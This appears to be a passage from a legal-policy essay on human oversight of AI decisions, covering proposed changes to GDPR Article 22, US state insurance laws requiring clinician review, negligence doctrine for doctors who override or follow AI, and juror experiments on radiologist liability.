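In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as well, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law that is separate from the AI omnibus that postponed Article 14. The proposal would replace the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions with a statement that controllers may make them only in the three permitted situations. It would also widen the contract exception, which would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

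*Beyond Simplification*, a position paper by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticises both changes. It objects that the first turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. This objection is not very convincing, because a rule that permits decisions "only where" one of three conditions holds forbids the same decisions as a rule that prohibits them unless one holds. The new wording would also remove the doubt about whether people have to invoke their right. The permissive wording might still influence how courts interpret borderline cases.

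The objection to the second change is stronger. At present the lender with a few hundred applications a month can't easily call automation necessary, because its officers could do the work. Under the proposal, their ability to do it would no longer count against the lender. EDRi expects automated decisions to become the default in areas such as credit and employment, and sees a risk that human intervention will become a formality.

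The proposal would largely solve the legal problem of the lender with the frightened officers. The lender could stop pretending that its officers decide, let the software refuse all 200 applicants, and review a case when somebody asks. But if one applicant in ten asked, a person would look at 20 files instead of 200. If the 30 promising applicants asked at that rate, the reviewer would see only 3 of their files. The number could be higher, because people with a good case may be more likely to ask, but many refused applicants won't know that they have a good case.

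The Council has been more cautious about the structure of Article 22 than about the contract exception. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the first compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The Council's later June draft (Council of the EU, 2026) restored the wording of a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Its recitals still kept the Commission's point that, for contracts, the fact that a human could also decide "does not prevent the controller from taking the decision by solely automated processing". Where several automated methods work equally well, the controller should use the least intrusive one. The draft also restated the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision.

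The member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a first attempt failed. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the position's main changes to the GDPR but doesn't mention Article 22. The wording may have changed since June, so the June draft shows the direction of the Council's thinking rather than its settled position. Article 22 doesn't seem to have caused the delay. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports late changes on trade secrets and the burden for small companies.

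Parliament had not adopted a position by late October, and negotiations can't begin until it does. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes the civil liberties and industry committees' joint draft from June. The draft largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier civil liberties draft proposed, so Parliament may resist the Commission on this point. But members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Rijo reports that the privacy group noyb rated 248 of the centre-right EPP group's amendments as weakening privacy. Until the two institutions agree on a text, the current Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling continue to apply.

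### American laws that reserve the decision to a person

Several American states have restricted how health insurers use AI. Before paying for a treatment, an insurer often checks whether it is medically necessary. California's SB 1120, which followed public anger about insurers' fast bulk denials, has regulated the use of AI and other software in these checks since January 2025. The law bars the software from acting to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

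Under SB 1120, an insurer may still use the software to gather records or suggest an answer, provided that it draws on the patient's own clinical information, doesn't rely solely on group data, and doesn't replace health care providers' decision-making. The law is less clear on whether software may approve care automatically. It bans software only from denying, delaying or modifying care, but it also reserves any determination of medical necessity to a clinician, and an approval is arguably such a determination.

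Other states passed their own versions in 2025, with important differences in wording:

- Nebraska prohibits an AI-based algorithm from being the *sole* basis for a denial on grounds of medical necessity, which resembles Article 22.
- Maryland, like California, prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care.
- Texas prohibits the reviewers from using an automated decision system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly", though they may use software for administrative support and fraud detection.
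- Arizona requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial individually, to exercise independent medical judgment, and not to rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

A Nebraska reviewer could probably give the software's recommendation a lot of weight as long as something else also supported the denial. In Texas, giving it any weight may be risky. Arizona's law applies regardless of the recommendation's source, so it equally covers a director who signs whatever comes from a nurse or a spreadsheet.

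For decisions outside health insurance, California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that are closer to Article 22. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, including those about jobs and housing. Businesses already using it must comply by 1 January 2027. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is nearly the same as the European regulators' test, but a business that fails it mainly has to give people notice, access to information and, with exceptions, a way to opt out.

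### Three demands on the same person

A legislator who wants human involvement can require that a person make the decision, take part in it, or be able to override the machine.

| | A person can override | A person takes part | A person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | Article 14, AI Act | Article 22, GDPR | SB 1120, California |
| Who must comply | The provider, with related duties for the deployer | The controller | The insurer |
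| If the person does nothing | The output may take effect | The controller needs an exception to go ahead | The insurer can't deny the care |
| If the person always follows the machine | No breach from that alone | The decision may become solely automated | A breach if the person didn't consider the individual case |

In Baum and Laux's terms, a switch is enough for the first demand, but the other two need a gate. A person who only adds a signature satisfies neither of those two. The demands can also overlap. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants will have to meet Article 14 through its software and Article 26 through its staffing, and Article 22 applies to the resulting decisions.

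The more a law requires of a person's own judgment, the less room it leaves for deferring to AI. The American insurance laws require a great deal of it, but they mostly avoid conflict with a negligence rule that would punish people for departing from correct AI recommendations, because they restrict denials. If the software recommends approving a scan and the insurer's doctor disagrees, the doctor can still approve it without violating a ban on automated denials, and the patient gets the scan. If the software correctly recommends a denial and the doctor overrides it, the mistake usually costs the insurer money rather than injuring the patient. In either case the doctor has little to fear from a patient's lawsuit, though an employer that tracks approvals may be a concern.

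A radiologist has no such safe direction in which to err, since either kind of mistake can harm the patient. If Arizona's requirement of independent judgment were extended to every scan, and courts also treated any departure from a correct flag as negligent, the two rules could therefore strictly contradict each other.

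## How negligence law judges a professional who overrides AI

Courts do not yet treat every override of a correct AI flag as negligent. As of December 2026, no reported judgment appears to have penalised or excused a professional for overriding an AI system. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-sponsored group of legal experts, published a statement on how English law deals with harm from AI. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the judge who presented it, said few cases about such harm had reached the courts, according to the Law Gazette.

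The closest analogies come from aviation. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) quotes a 1983 article on autopilot litigation, according to which a court may infer negligence if a pilot switched from autopilot to manual control in a crisis. It also cites a 1949 American decision that the people in charge of a plane under "robot control" must keep a constant lookout. A pilot can therefore be negligent for overriding the machine or for trusting it, and the same is probably true of a radiologist.

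### Professional custom and its limits

To decide whether a professional was careful enough, courts usually start with what other members of the profession do. In the leading English case, *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy after the doctors gave no relaxant drugs and used no manual restraint. Doctors at the time differed on whether to take these precautions, and the defendants won because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted their practice as proper. Under *Bolam*, a doctor can win even if many competent colleagues would have done something else.

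In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords held that expert opinion supporting a defendant must also have a logical basis, so the experts must have weighed the risks and benefits. The defendant still won, although a child had died after doctors failed to intubate. But Berz (2026) points out in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that courts have since used *Bolitho* to scrutinise doctors who did not use available diagnostic technology. In *Marriott* (1999), the court found it logically indefensible not to refer a patient for tests, because the possible harm, though unlikely, was so grave.

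If a radiologist in England overrides a correct AI flag and the patient sues, the defence will look for radiologists who would have reported the scan the same way. The patient's lawyer will argue that their opinion isn't logical if it ignores a reliable warning. The radiologist has a good deal of protection under *Bolam* today, but a court can use *Bolitho* to withdraw it as the evidence for the software improves.

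American courts traditionally deferred even more to medical custom, but much less to the customs of other trades. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court held a tugboat's owner liable for losses in a storm because the boat had no working radio to receive weather warnings. Most owners didn't supply radios either, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

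The Supreme Court of Washington applied this reasoning to doctors in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because the disease is rare at that age. The court held that the defendants should have tested the plaintiff anyway, since the test was cheap and the disease does serious damage. Critics attacked the decision, and no other court followed it directly, but many states have since moved away from deferring to medical custom. Froomkin and colleagues cite a count from 2000 in which a dozen states had expressly rejected such deference and another nine had rephrased their standard in terms of a reasonable physician. By 2009, almost half the states used an objective standard of reasonable care. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, approved a restatement of medical malpractice law, which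 binds only the courts that adopt it. The restatement gives custom considerable weight without making it conclusive.

The standard of care can change quickly when a technology works. In 1910 a court in Washington would not direct a verdict against a doctor who had taken no x-ray, because witnesses testified that doctors used x-rays only "as a matter of extreme care". By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to x-ray an injured eye could be enough to establish negligence unless the doctor rebutted it. Courts can also move too quickly. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of the fetus during labour would halve deaths, intellectual disability and cerebral palsy. Froomkin and colleagues report that later studies undermined this but malpractice verdicts continued.

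### Learned Hand's formula

Hand later gave American courts a way to decide which precautions are worth taking. Under the formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm that it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a radiologist is about to override a flag and could first ask a colleague for a second reading. The colleague's time costs $150, and the delay to treatment has an expected cost of $3,850, so B is $4,000. If there is a 1% chance that the second reading would prevent a hemorrhage with a loss of $1 million, P × L is $10,000, and skipping it is negligent. If the chance is only 0.1%, P × L is $1,000, and the radiologist can reasonably skip it.

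The formula can also be applied to the override. The burden of following a flag is mostly the harm to patients who have no bleed and go without t-PA. In the invented example from the first section, the AI system was right in one disagreement out of ten, and wrongly overriding it did five times as much harm as wrongly deferring to it, so B is 0.9 and P × L is 0.5. Because B is larger, the override is reasonable, even in the one case out of ten where the flag turns out to be right.

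With the same ratio of harms, an override fails the test once the AI system is right in more than one disagreement out of six. At exactly one in six, both sides of the formula equal 5/6. An override can therefore fail even when the radiologist is right more often than the AI system. If the system is right in two disagreements out of ten, the radiologist is right four times as often, but following the flag still does less expected harm than overriding it (0.8 against 1.0).

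English courts weigh the size of the risk, the seriousness of the harm, the burden of precautions and the social value of the conduct. They don't use the formula as a legal test, but Berz treats it as a way of making these factors explicit.

### Why better AI might push doctors out of diagnosis

Froomkin and colleagues argue that malpractice law will first make doctors use AI, then make them afraid to disagree with it, and finally help remove them. They assume that an AI system becomes measurably better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis. In the simplest case, it misses fewer diseases without raising more false alarms, or raises fewer false alarms without missing more diseases.

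Courts then make the system part of the standard of care. Froomkin and colleagues expect this to happen fast, because software avoids many of the problems that slow the adoption of medical technology. Surgeons don't have to learn a risky new procedure to use it, and a hospital can send its scans to a computer elsewhere. Even expensive equipment can become compulsory. An MRI machine can cost up to $3 million, but many patients share the cost, and in many cases failing to use one would be malpractice. States that judge doctors by reasonable care could require AI as soon as the evidence is clear, whereas states that defer to custom would wait until most specialists used it.

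Overriding an AI system becomes legally dangerous for a doctor once the system has a better record than the doctor. If the doctor rejects a flag that was correct, the patient's lawyer can point to that record. Froomkin and colleagues call this a "terrible malpractice risk" and expect insurers to be reluctant to allow such overrides.

The hospital is now paying for software and for doctors who rarely dare to disagree with it. To save money, the hospital gives each doctor more cases to check. The checks become less careful, but the doctor's liability stays the same. Eventually the doctors rebel, their insurance premiums cancel out the savings, or the software becomes so reliable that hospitals and insurers remove the doctors from the process. Students then avoid the specialty. New training data come mostly from the software's diagnoses, and few people remain who could spot its mistakes.

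Froomkin and colleagues accept that a doctor and a machine together may outperform either alone. The combination would then become the standard of care, unless it was prohibitively expensive, but they expect the doctor's contribution to shrink as AI improves. In some tasks, the doctor's contribution may already be negative. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning on written cases, in which doctors with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The doctors' involvement didn't help, but this doesn't show that they overrode good advice, since they may have asked the model poor questions.

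The weakest step in the argument is from a duty to *use* AI to a duty to *follow* it. The radio, the x-ray and the glaucoma test would have given the defendants information they failed to obtain. None of those cases involved a professional who had the information, considered it and reasonably disagreed. A captain who hears a storm warning and sails anyway needs a good explanation, but a court would consider it.

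An AI system that is more accurate on average can still be wrong when it disagrees with a professional. Suppose an AI system classifies 95% of 1,000 scans correctly and a radiologist 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 140 scans, and the AI system will be right on 95 of these and the radiologist on 45. If the radiologist always defers, 50 scans will be reported wrongly, including the 45 that the radiologist had read correctly. A radiologist who can recognise some of those 45, perhaps because the patient moved during the scan, will do better than the AI system alone, but should usually defer if they can't.

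Froomkin and colleagues acknowledge part of this in a footnote, writing that a doctor who believes the AI's diagnosis is wrong has a duty to step in. On their account, negligence law can therefore create a dilemma for a doctor even without an oversight mandate. The doctor is at fault for accepting a diagnosis they believe is wrong, but takes a serious legal risk by rejecting it.

### Liability under today's standard of care

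The law has not reached the point that Froomkin and colleagues predict. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) considered eight scenarios, which vary by whether the AI system recommends standard care, whether its recommendation is correct, and whether the doctor follows it. They concluded that, under current law, a doctor faces liability only for departing from standard care and injuring the patient as a result.

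Suppose the standard dose of a drug is 10 mg, but the AI system sometimes recommends 20 mg. In four of the eight scenarios, the outcome is good for the patient, so nobody has a claim. The table covers the other four. Its last column applies the same reasoning to a future in which following the AI system is standard care.

| AI recommends | The right dose | The doctor gives | Liability today | If following AI becomes standard care |
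|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 10 mg | 20 mg | Likely | Likely |
| 10 mg | 20 mg | 10 mg | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 20 mg | 20 mg | 10 mg | Unlikely | Possible |
| 20 mg | 10 mg | 20 mg | Likely | Unlikely, if relying on the AI was reasonable |

Today a doctor who always gives the usual 10 mg dose is safe from liability whatever the AI system recommends. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the conclusion of Price and colleagues that the "safest" way to use medical AI is as a "confirmatory tool" for decisions that doctors would make anyway. Using AI this way wastes much of its value, because a system that only confirms the usual dose can't improve on it. MedTech Dive's summary notes that Price and colleagues also expected the law to change if AI became part of the standard of care.

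The law would probably start protecting doctors who follow AI before it started punishing those who don't. Under *Bolam*, a doctor who gives 20 mg on the software's advice needs the support of only one responsible body of opinion. To hold a doctor who gives 10 mg liable, a court would have to find that no responsible body still supports ignoring the advice, or that any such support is illogical. Many American states have a similar defence for treatments that only a minority of doctors support. Froomkin and colleagues think this defence generally wouldn't protect doctors who refuse to modernise when a new technology is demonstrably better, but there could be several years in which following and overriding the AI are both defensible.

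Surgeons don't seem to think the standard of care has changed yet. Medical Economics (2025) describes focus groups in which 18 surgeons from the United States and the EU did not regard AI as part of standard care, though many expected it to become so. The group was small and covered only one specialty, and AI may become standard in reading mammograms years before it does in surgery.

The scenarios fit drug doses better than scans, because there is no "standard" answer to whether a particular scan shows a bleed. Standard care means reading the scan competently. A radiologist who does that and rejects the AI's flag is following standard care in Price and colleagues' sense, so should be fairly safe under current doctrine. Jurors may see it differently. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites American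 experiments in which jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice.

### Berz's conditions for a duty to follow AI

Berz denies that an AI system's better average performance can by itself create a duty to follow it. One reason is that doctors often can't tell how far published accuracy figures apply to their own patients. A doctor who prescribes a drug may not know the details of the trials, but can rely on the drug having met clear standards of safety and efficacy. Berz argues that regulatory approval of AI doesn't yet offer the same assurance.

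Berz also objects that an AI system may outperform the average doctor without outperforming the particular doctor using it. That is true, but it mainly helps defendants who are better than average. As Berz explains, negligence law holds everyone in a profession to a common standard, partly so that courts don't have to tailor it to each person's ability. An outstanding radiologist could use a strong personal record as evidence that an override was sensible. But a mediocre one can't ask for a lower standard, and software that beats the average radiologist probably beats a mediocre one by a wider margin.

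Another argument is that English courts are reluctant to decide individual cases on population statistics. For example, judges have refused to accept data on how often exposure leads to disease as sufficient proof that it caused one claimant's illness. But those cases concern the cause of a past injury, while the standard of care concerns a choice made under uncertainty. A radiologist looking at an ambiguous scan may have little to go on except how often each answer has been right.

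Berz's concern about minorities is stronger. A system can be better on average but worse for patients with rare conditions or from groups that its training data barely covered. If courts required doctors to follow the system because of its average performance, these patients would get worse care under a rule that improved care for everyone else.

Berz therefore proposes that a duty to follow an AI recommendation can arise only if four conditions hold:

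- **Lawful use.** The device has regulatory approval, and the hospital uses it for its approved purpose.
- **Institutional endorsement.** A body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance for the NHS in England, has recommended it. Widespread professional use could eventually take the place of a formal recommendation.
- **Applicability.** The system suits this patient and this clinical question.
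- **Interpretability.** The doctor can understand, in clinically relevant terms, why the system produced this output.

If any of these four is missing, the doctor remains free to decide and should not be liable for a reasonable and transparent decision. If all four are present, departing from the recommendation isn't automatically negligent, but the doctor has to explain it. English courts already treat clinical guidelines this way. They expect a doctor who departs from established protocols to explain why, and may infer negligence if there is no explanation.

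Berz accepts that a doctor may decline to use an endorsed tool at all for reasons such as the patient's informed refusal or a case outside the system's design, but not for "mere unease or anecdotal dissatisfaction". A similar standard would make sense for overrides. A radiologist could justify one by writing that the bright area the software flagged was calcium, which can look like blood on a CT scan, and that it was in the same place on last year's scan, but not by writing only "I disagree with the AI".

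This account is compatible with human oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the radiologist be able to reject the flag, and Berz would let them reject it if they can explain why. A competent professional should be able to do that anyway.

### When the system is far better but hard to explain

Berz's last condition becomes harder to defend if AI keeps improving. Suppose NICE endorses a bleed detector, and an audit finds 1,000 disagreements between the software and radiologists on scans like the one in question. The software was right in 950 of them, but nobody can explain its individual flags. Under Berz's framework, the radiologist has no duty to follow the next flag, because a recommendation the doctor "cannot interrogate" can't readily support one.

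A court might well disagree. Berz's own comparison with drugs counts against the condition, since doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands if good trials show that they work. If there were the same kind of evidence for AI, the lack of an explanation would matter much less. Under *Bolitho*, experts who support ignoring the flag would also have to show that they had weighed the risks and benefits, and "we don't know how it works" is a weak reason to ignore a system with a record of 950 out of 1,000.

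The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement also puts more weight on effectiveness than on explanation. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* describes one of its examples, a radiologist who fails to use an "extremely effective" AI system. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) adds that the radiologist would be especially open to criticism if the decision not to use it couldn't withstand logical analysis, though *Bolam* is likely to remain central. The statement treats AI as a tool like any other and, in a passage that Legal Futures reproduces, makes breach depend on any professional guidance and on expert evidence about what competent professionals do. But the statement doesn't bind judges, and the example concerns a failure to use AI rather than a refusal to follow it.

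In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each scan without AI. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. This is strong evidence for using the system, and the sort of trial that Berz says is missing. But MASAI compared two ways of organising screening and did not test whether patients do better when a radiologist who disagrees with the software defers to it. It therefore supports a duty to use AI far more than a duty to defer to it.

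Explanations are still worth having. The software was wrong in 50 of the 1,000 disagreements, and a radiologist who can't see why it flagged a scan will find it harder to recognise those cases. But explanations can also mislead, and Berz concedes that interpretability tools and confidence scores sometimes overwhelm doctors.

Whether the framework is defensible depends on what counts as interpretable. Berz doesn't require doctors to understand the algorithm, and suggests that an interface could show the main features behind an estimate, its margin of uncertainty, and whether the patient is unlike those in the training data. If the last two are enough, many opaque systems could qualify, and the framework is defensible. If doctors need a reason for every output, the framework would excuse overrides that cause a lot of avoidable harm. It would be better to treat interpretability as one factor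 among several, so that a poor explanation makes an override easier to justify but can't outweigh the system's excellent record.

Even if an AI had an excellent record, courts would not have to make doctors obey it. Berz suggests that hospitals could send serious disagreements between a doctor and the AI to a second doctor, as they already do with some disagreements between staff. A court could then hold that the radiologist was negligent for reporting "no bleed" without asking anyone, while leaving the final decision to the two doctors. This would work less well at night in a small hospital, where a second doctor may not be available and the patient needs t-PA soon.

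### Causation and hindsight

To prove that a careless override caused the injury, a patient in England must show what would *probably* have happened with proper care. If the radiologist's mistake was to skip a second reading, the patient must show that the second reader would probably have found the bleed. If the second reader had only a 40% chance of finding it, the claim normally fails, although the reading may have been well justified under Hand's formula. Some American states would compensate the patient for the lost chance.

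Part of causation is easier to prove when a doctor has overridden an AI system's flag. If the doctor never used the system, the patient has to reconstruct what it would have found, which Clyde & Co warns may be difficult. Froomkin and colleagues note that this could require a perfect snapshot of the data available to the system at the time. If the doctor instead rejected a correct output, that output is already on file, though the patient must still show that acting on it would have avoided the harm.

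If the bleed would have caused some damage even without t-PA, it may be enough to show that the drug materially contributed to the damage. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final version of the Taskforce's statement added a discussion of this approach. According to Clyde & Co, the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why the approach couldn't apply to harm from AI.

Missing records can help the patient too. Berz discusses *Keefe* (2010), in which the court judged the claimant's evidence more favourably because the employer had not taken compulsory noise measurements. In *Shawe-Lincoln* (2012), by contrast, the court drew no such inference from a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to keep it. A court may therefore be more willing to believe the patient if a hospital deletes its AI logs in breach of a duty to keep them.

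The flag on file also makes hindsight bias more likely. Judges are supposed to assess a decision by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. But the court sees only the override that went wrong, next to a correct warning, and not the false flags that the same radiologist rightly rejected.

An example from Berz's article shows how misleading this can be. About 1% of the women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and the test detects 90% of cancers but also flags 9% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, it flags 9 of the 10 with cancer and about 89 of the 990 without it, so only about 9% of the 98 flags are correct. If a doctor examines a flagged woman carefully and decides against a biopsy, that decision may have been reasonable even if she turns out to have cancer. To judge it fairly, a court needs to know how often such flags are right and what else the doctor knew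 about her. It should also be wary when experts easily find the tumour on the old scan, because they already know it is there.

### Liability for following AI that is wrong

Deferring to the AI system may also be negligent. In Berz's example, an AI tool misses a brain tumour, so the doctor stops investigating and the tumour grows until the harm is irreversible. Relying on the tool would normally be reasonable if NICE had recommended it, but might not be if the patient belonged to a group for which nobody had validated it, or if other test results contradicted its output. Where a mistake could be fatal and the doctor cannot discern the reason for the system's output, Berz thinks the doctor may have to investigate further by conventional means. Froomkin and colleagues would also hold doctors liable for accepting a diagnosis that any reasonable doctor would recognise as absurd.

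British organisations that defend doctors against claims similarly advise that doctors must treat AI as "just another tool", and can't defend a negligence claim merely by showing that the AI was faulty (Pye, 2026, *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn*). One of them, the Medical Protection Society, also objects to doctors automatically bearing the liability when someone else developed, supplied or implemented the tool, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*.

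Following the system still gives the doctor a legal advantage. If the doctor reasonably relied on a wrong output, Clyde & Co expects the defence to argue that there was no breach of duty, which would defeat the claim against the doctor. An NHS trust can't escape its own duty to the patient by blaming defective software, but if nobody at the trust was careless, the patient may have to pursue the company behind the system. That is difficult in England because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers defective products and may not extend to software that isn't part of a physical device. A patient may therefore recover nothing when a doctor reasonably followed a wrong output, but can at least challenge the doctor's decision after a wrong override.

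## What disagreeing with AI costs in front of a jury

Under current doctrine, a radiologist who reads a scan competently and rejects the AI's flag for a good reason should not be liable. But in an American malpractice trial, a jury usually decides whether the reading was competent, and the jurors already know that the patient was harmed. There are no reported verdicts to study, so researchers have presented hypothetical cases to members of the public.

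### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Bernstein and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The team recruited 1,334 adults in the United States and used two lawsuits, according to *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025). In one, a radiologist reports no bleed in the stroke patient from the first section. In the other, a radiologist misses a lung cancer and the patient dies.

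The radiologist misses the abnormality in every version, and only the information about AI varies. Some participants read nothing about AI. Others learned that the AI system had flagged the abnormality, or that it had also missed it, and two further groups also learned how often the system makes mistakes. All participants then answered one yes-or-no question, "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff.

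| What participants read about AI | Sided with the plaintiff in the bleed case |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative findings are wrong | 34.0% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% |

In the bleed case, the share of participants who sided with the plaintiff was about 17 percentage points higher when the radiologist had rejected a correct AI flag than when there was no AI. The gap was similar in the cancer case, where 78.7% sided with the plaintiff after a correct flag, compared with 63.5% to 65.2% in the groups that read about no AI or about an AI that also missed the cancer. In both cases, the difference between having no AI and having one that missed the abnormality could easily be due to chance. Jurors therefore seem to blame a radiologist more for rejecting a correct flag, but not much less when the AI made the same mistake. Bernstein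 says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that the size of the effect surprised the team, and suspects that people think of AI as "magic".

Radiologists can still lose fewer lawsuits with AI than without it. Suppose a radiologist working alone would miss ten bleeds over several years, every patient with a missed bleed sues, and the radiologist loses at the rates in the table. The radiologist would lose 10 × 0.563 = 5.6 cases. If an AI system flags eight of those bleeds and the radiologist accepts six of the flags, four misses remain, two with a rejected flag and two that the AI also missed. The radiologist would then lose 2 × 0.729 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.5 cases. Rejecting a flag makes the radiologist more likely to lose the case over that bleed, but in this example the AI system reduces the number of missed bleeds from ten to four.

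Participants were more lenient when they were told the AI's error rate. The *false omission rate* is the share of an AI system's negative findings that are wrong. When participants learned that this rate was 1%, the share siding with the plaintiff in the bleed case fell from 50.0% to 34.0%, and in the cancer case it fell to 56.4%. They may have thought that if such a reliable system missed the bleed, it must have been hard to see. But a low false omission rate is weak evidence that a system is reliable. If 10 scans in 1,000 show a bleed, software that never flags anything also has a false omission rate of 1%, because only 10 of its 1,000 negative findings are wrong.

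The *false discovery rate* is the share of an AI system's positive findings that are wrong. Participants who learned that it was 50% were more forgiving of a radiologist who had rejected a correct flag. This number is more useful to a jury, because it means that a flag alone is as likely to be wrong as right. However, it covers all flags, while the lawsuit concerns one that the radiologist rejected after looking at the scan. A radiologist who rejects only flags that look obviously false might be right in 98% of those rejections, and evidence of that would be a much better defence than the 50% figure.

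### Looking at the scan twice

In March 2026 the same group published a second experiment that reused the bleed case, in *Nature Health*. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the researchers first told the 282 participants that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use. In both versions of the case, the AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist rejected the flag. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the flag, and in the other the radiologist read it without the AI's result and then again with it.

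After the single reading, 106 of 142 participants (nearly 75%) sided with the plaintiff, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after two readings. Those counts give a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 33 percentage points for the difference, so the effect is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain. The 53% is close to the 56% who sided with the plaintiff in the earlier experiment when there was no AI.

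Disagreement with AI therefore doesn't fully explain the penalty. The radiologist who read the scan twice also contradicted the flag, and arguably missed the bleed twice. Participants may have seen the extra reading as a sign of care, or they may have valued an opinion formed before the radiologist saw the flag. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the experiment didn't explore the reasons. If the extra reading helped because it showed care, other signs of care, such as a note explaining why the flag looked false, might help too.

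Bernstein acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading everything twice takes time. The participants were also told as fact that the radiologist had looked twice, but a real defendant would have to prove it, perhaps with a time-stamped first report.

### Chemotherapy doses and German experts

The two radiology experiments can't show whether jurors punish wrong overrides more than wrong deference, because neither includes a radiologist who follows a false flag. An earlier experiment on drug doses, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), allows that comparison. It surveyed about 2,000 American adults in March 2020, using scenarios adapted from Price and colleagues.

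In the experiment's scenario, a physician is treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The physician either accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose, which makes four versions, and the patient is harmed in all of them. The AI's advice is therefore wrong when the physician accepts it and right when the physician rejects it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a low score suggests liability.

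Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with new American participants and added German adults. They also recruited physicians from four German academic hospitals in 2023 and 2024. The table gives the average ratings after exclusions.

| AI recommends | Physician gives | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German physicians | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
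| Standard dose | Nonstandard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose | Nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

In every group, the physician who rejected a recommendation for the standard dose received the lowest rating. That physician departed from both the AI system and standard care, so to isolate the AI's effect, we can compare physicians who gave the same dose. In the 2020 survey, the AI's support added 1.22 points at either dose (5.77 − 4.55 and 5.09 − 3.87), while giving the standard dose added only 0.68 points. American laypeople thus gave more weight to agreement with the AI than to standard care, although the doctrine still depends mostly on standard care.

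By 2023, the AI's support added only 0.42 points to the American public's ratings, about a third of its earlier effect, and the standard dose added 0.29. The pattern did survive several years of rapid change in AI, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the effect became much smaller. People may have grown more used to AI mistakes, or the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people. Anyone using the 2020 numbers to predict a verdict today would probably overstate the penalty.

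Tacconelli and colleagues found that accepting and rejecting the AI system's advice were statistically equivalent when it recommended the nonstandard dose. But their margin for equivalence was half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points for the American sample, which is larger than the 0.71-point gap they treat as a real effect when the AI recommended the standard dose. The confidence intervals are more informative, and they rule out an advantage from accepting larger than about 0.4 points among the American public and about 0.7 points among the German physicians. There could still be a modest penalty for rejecting unusual advice in Germany.

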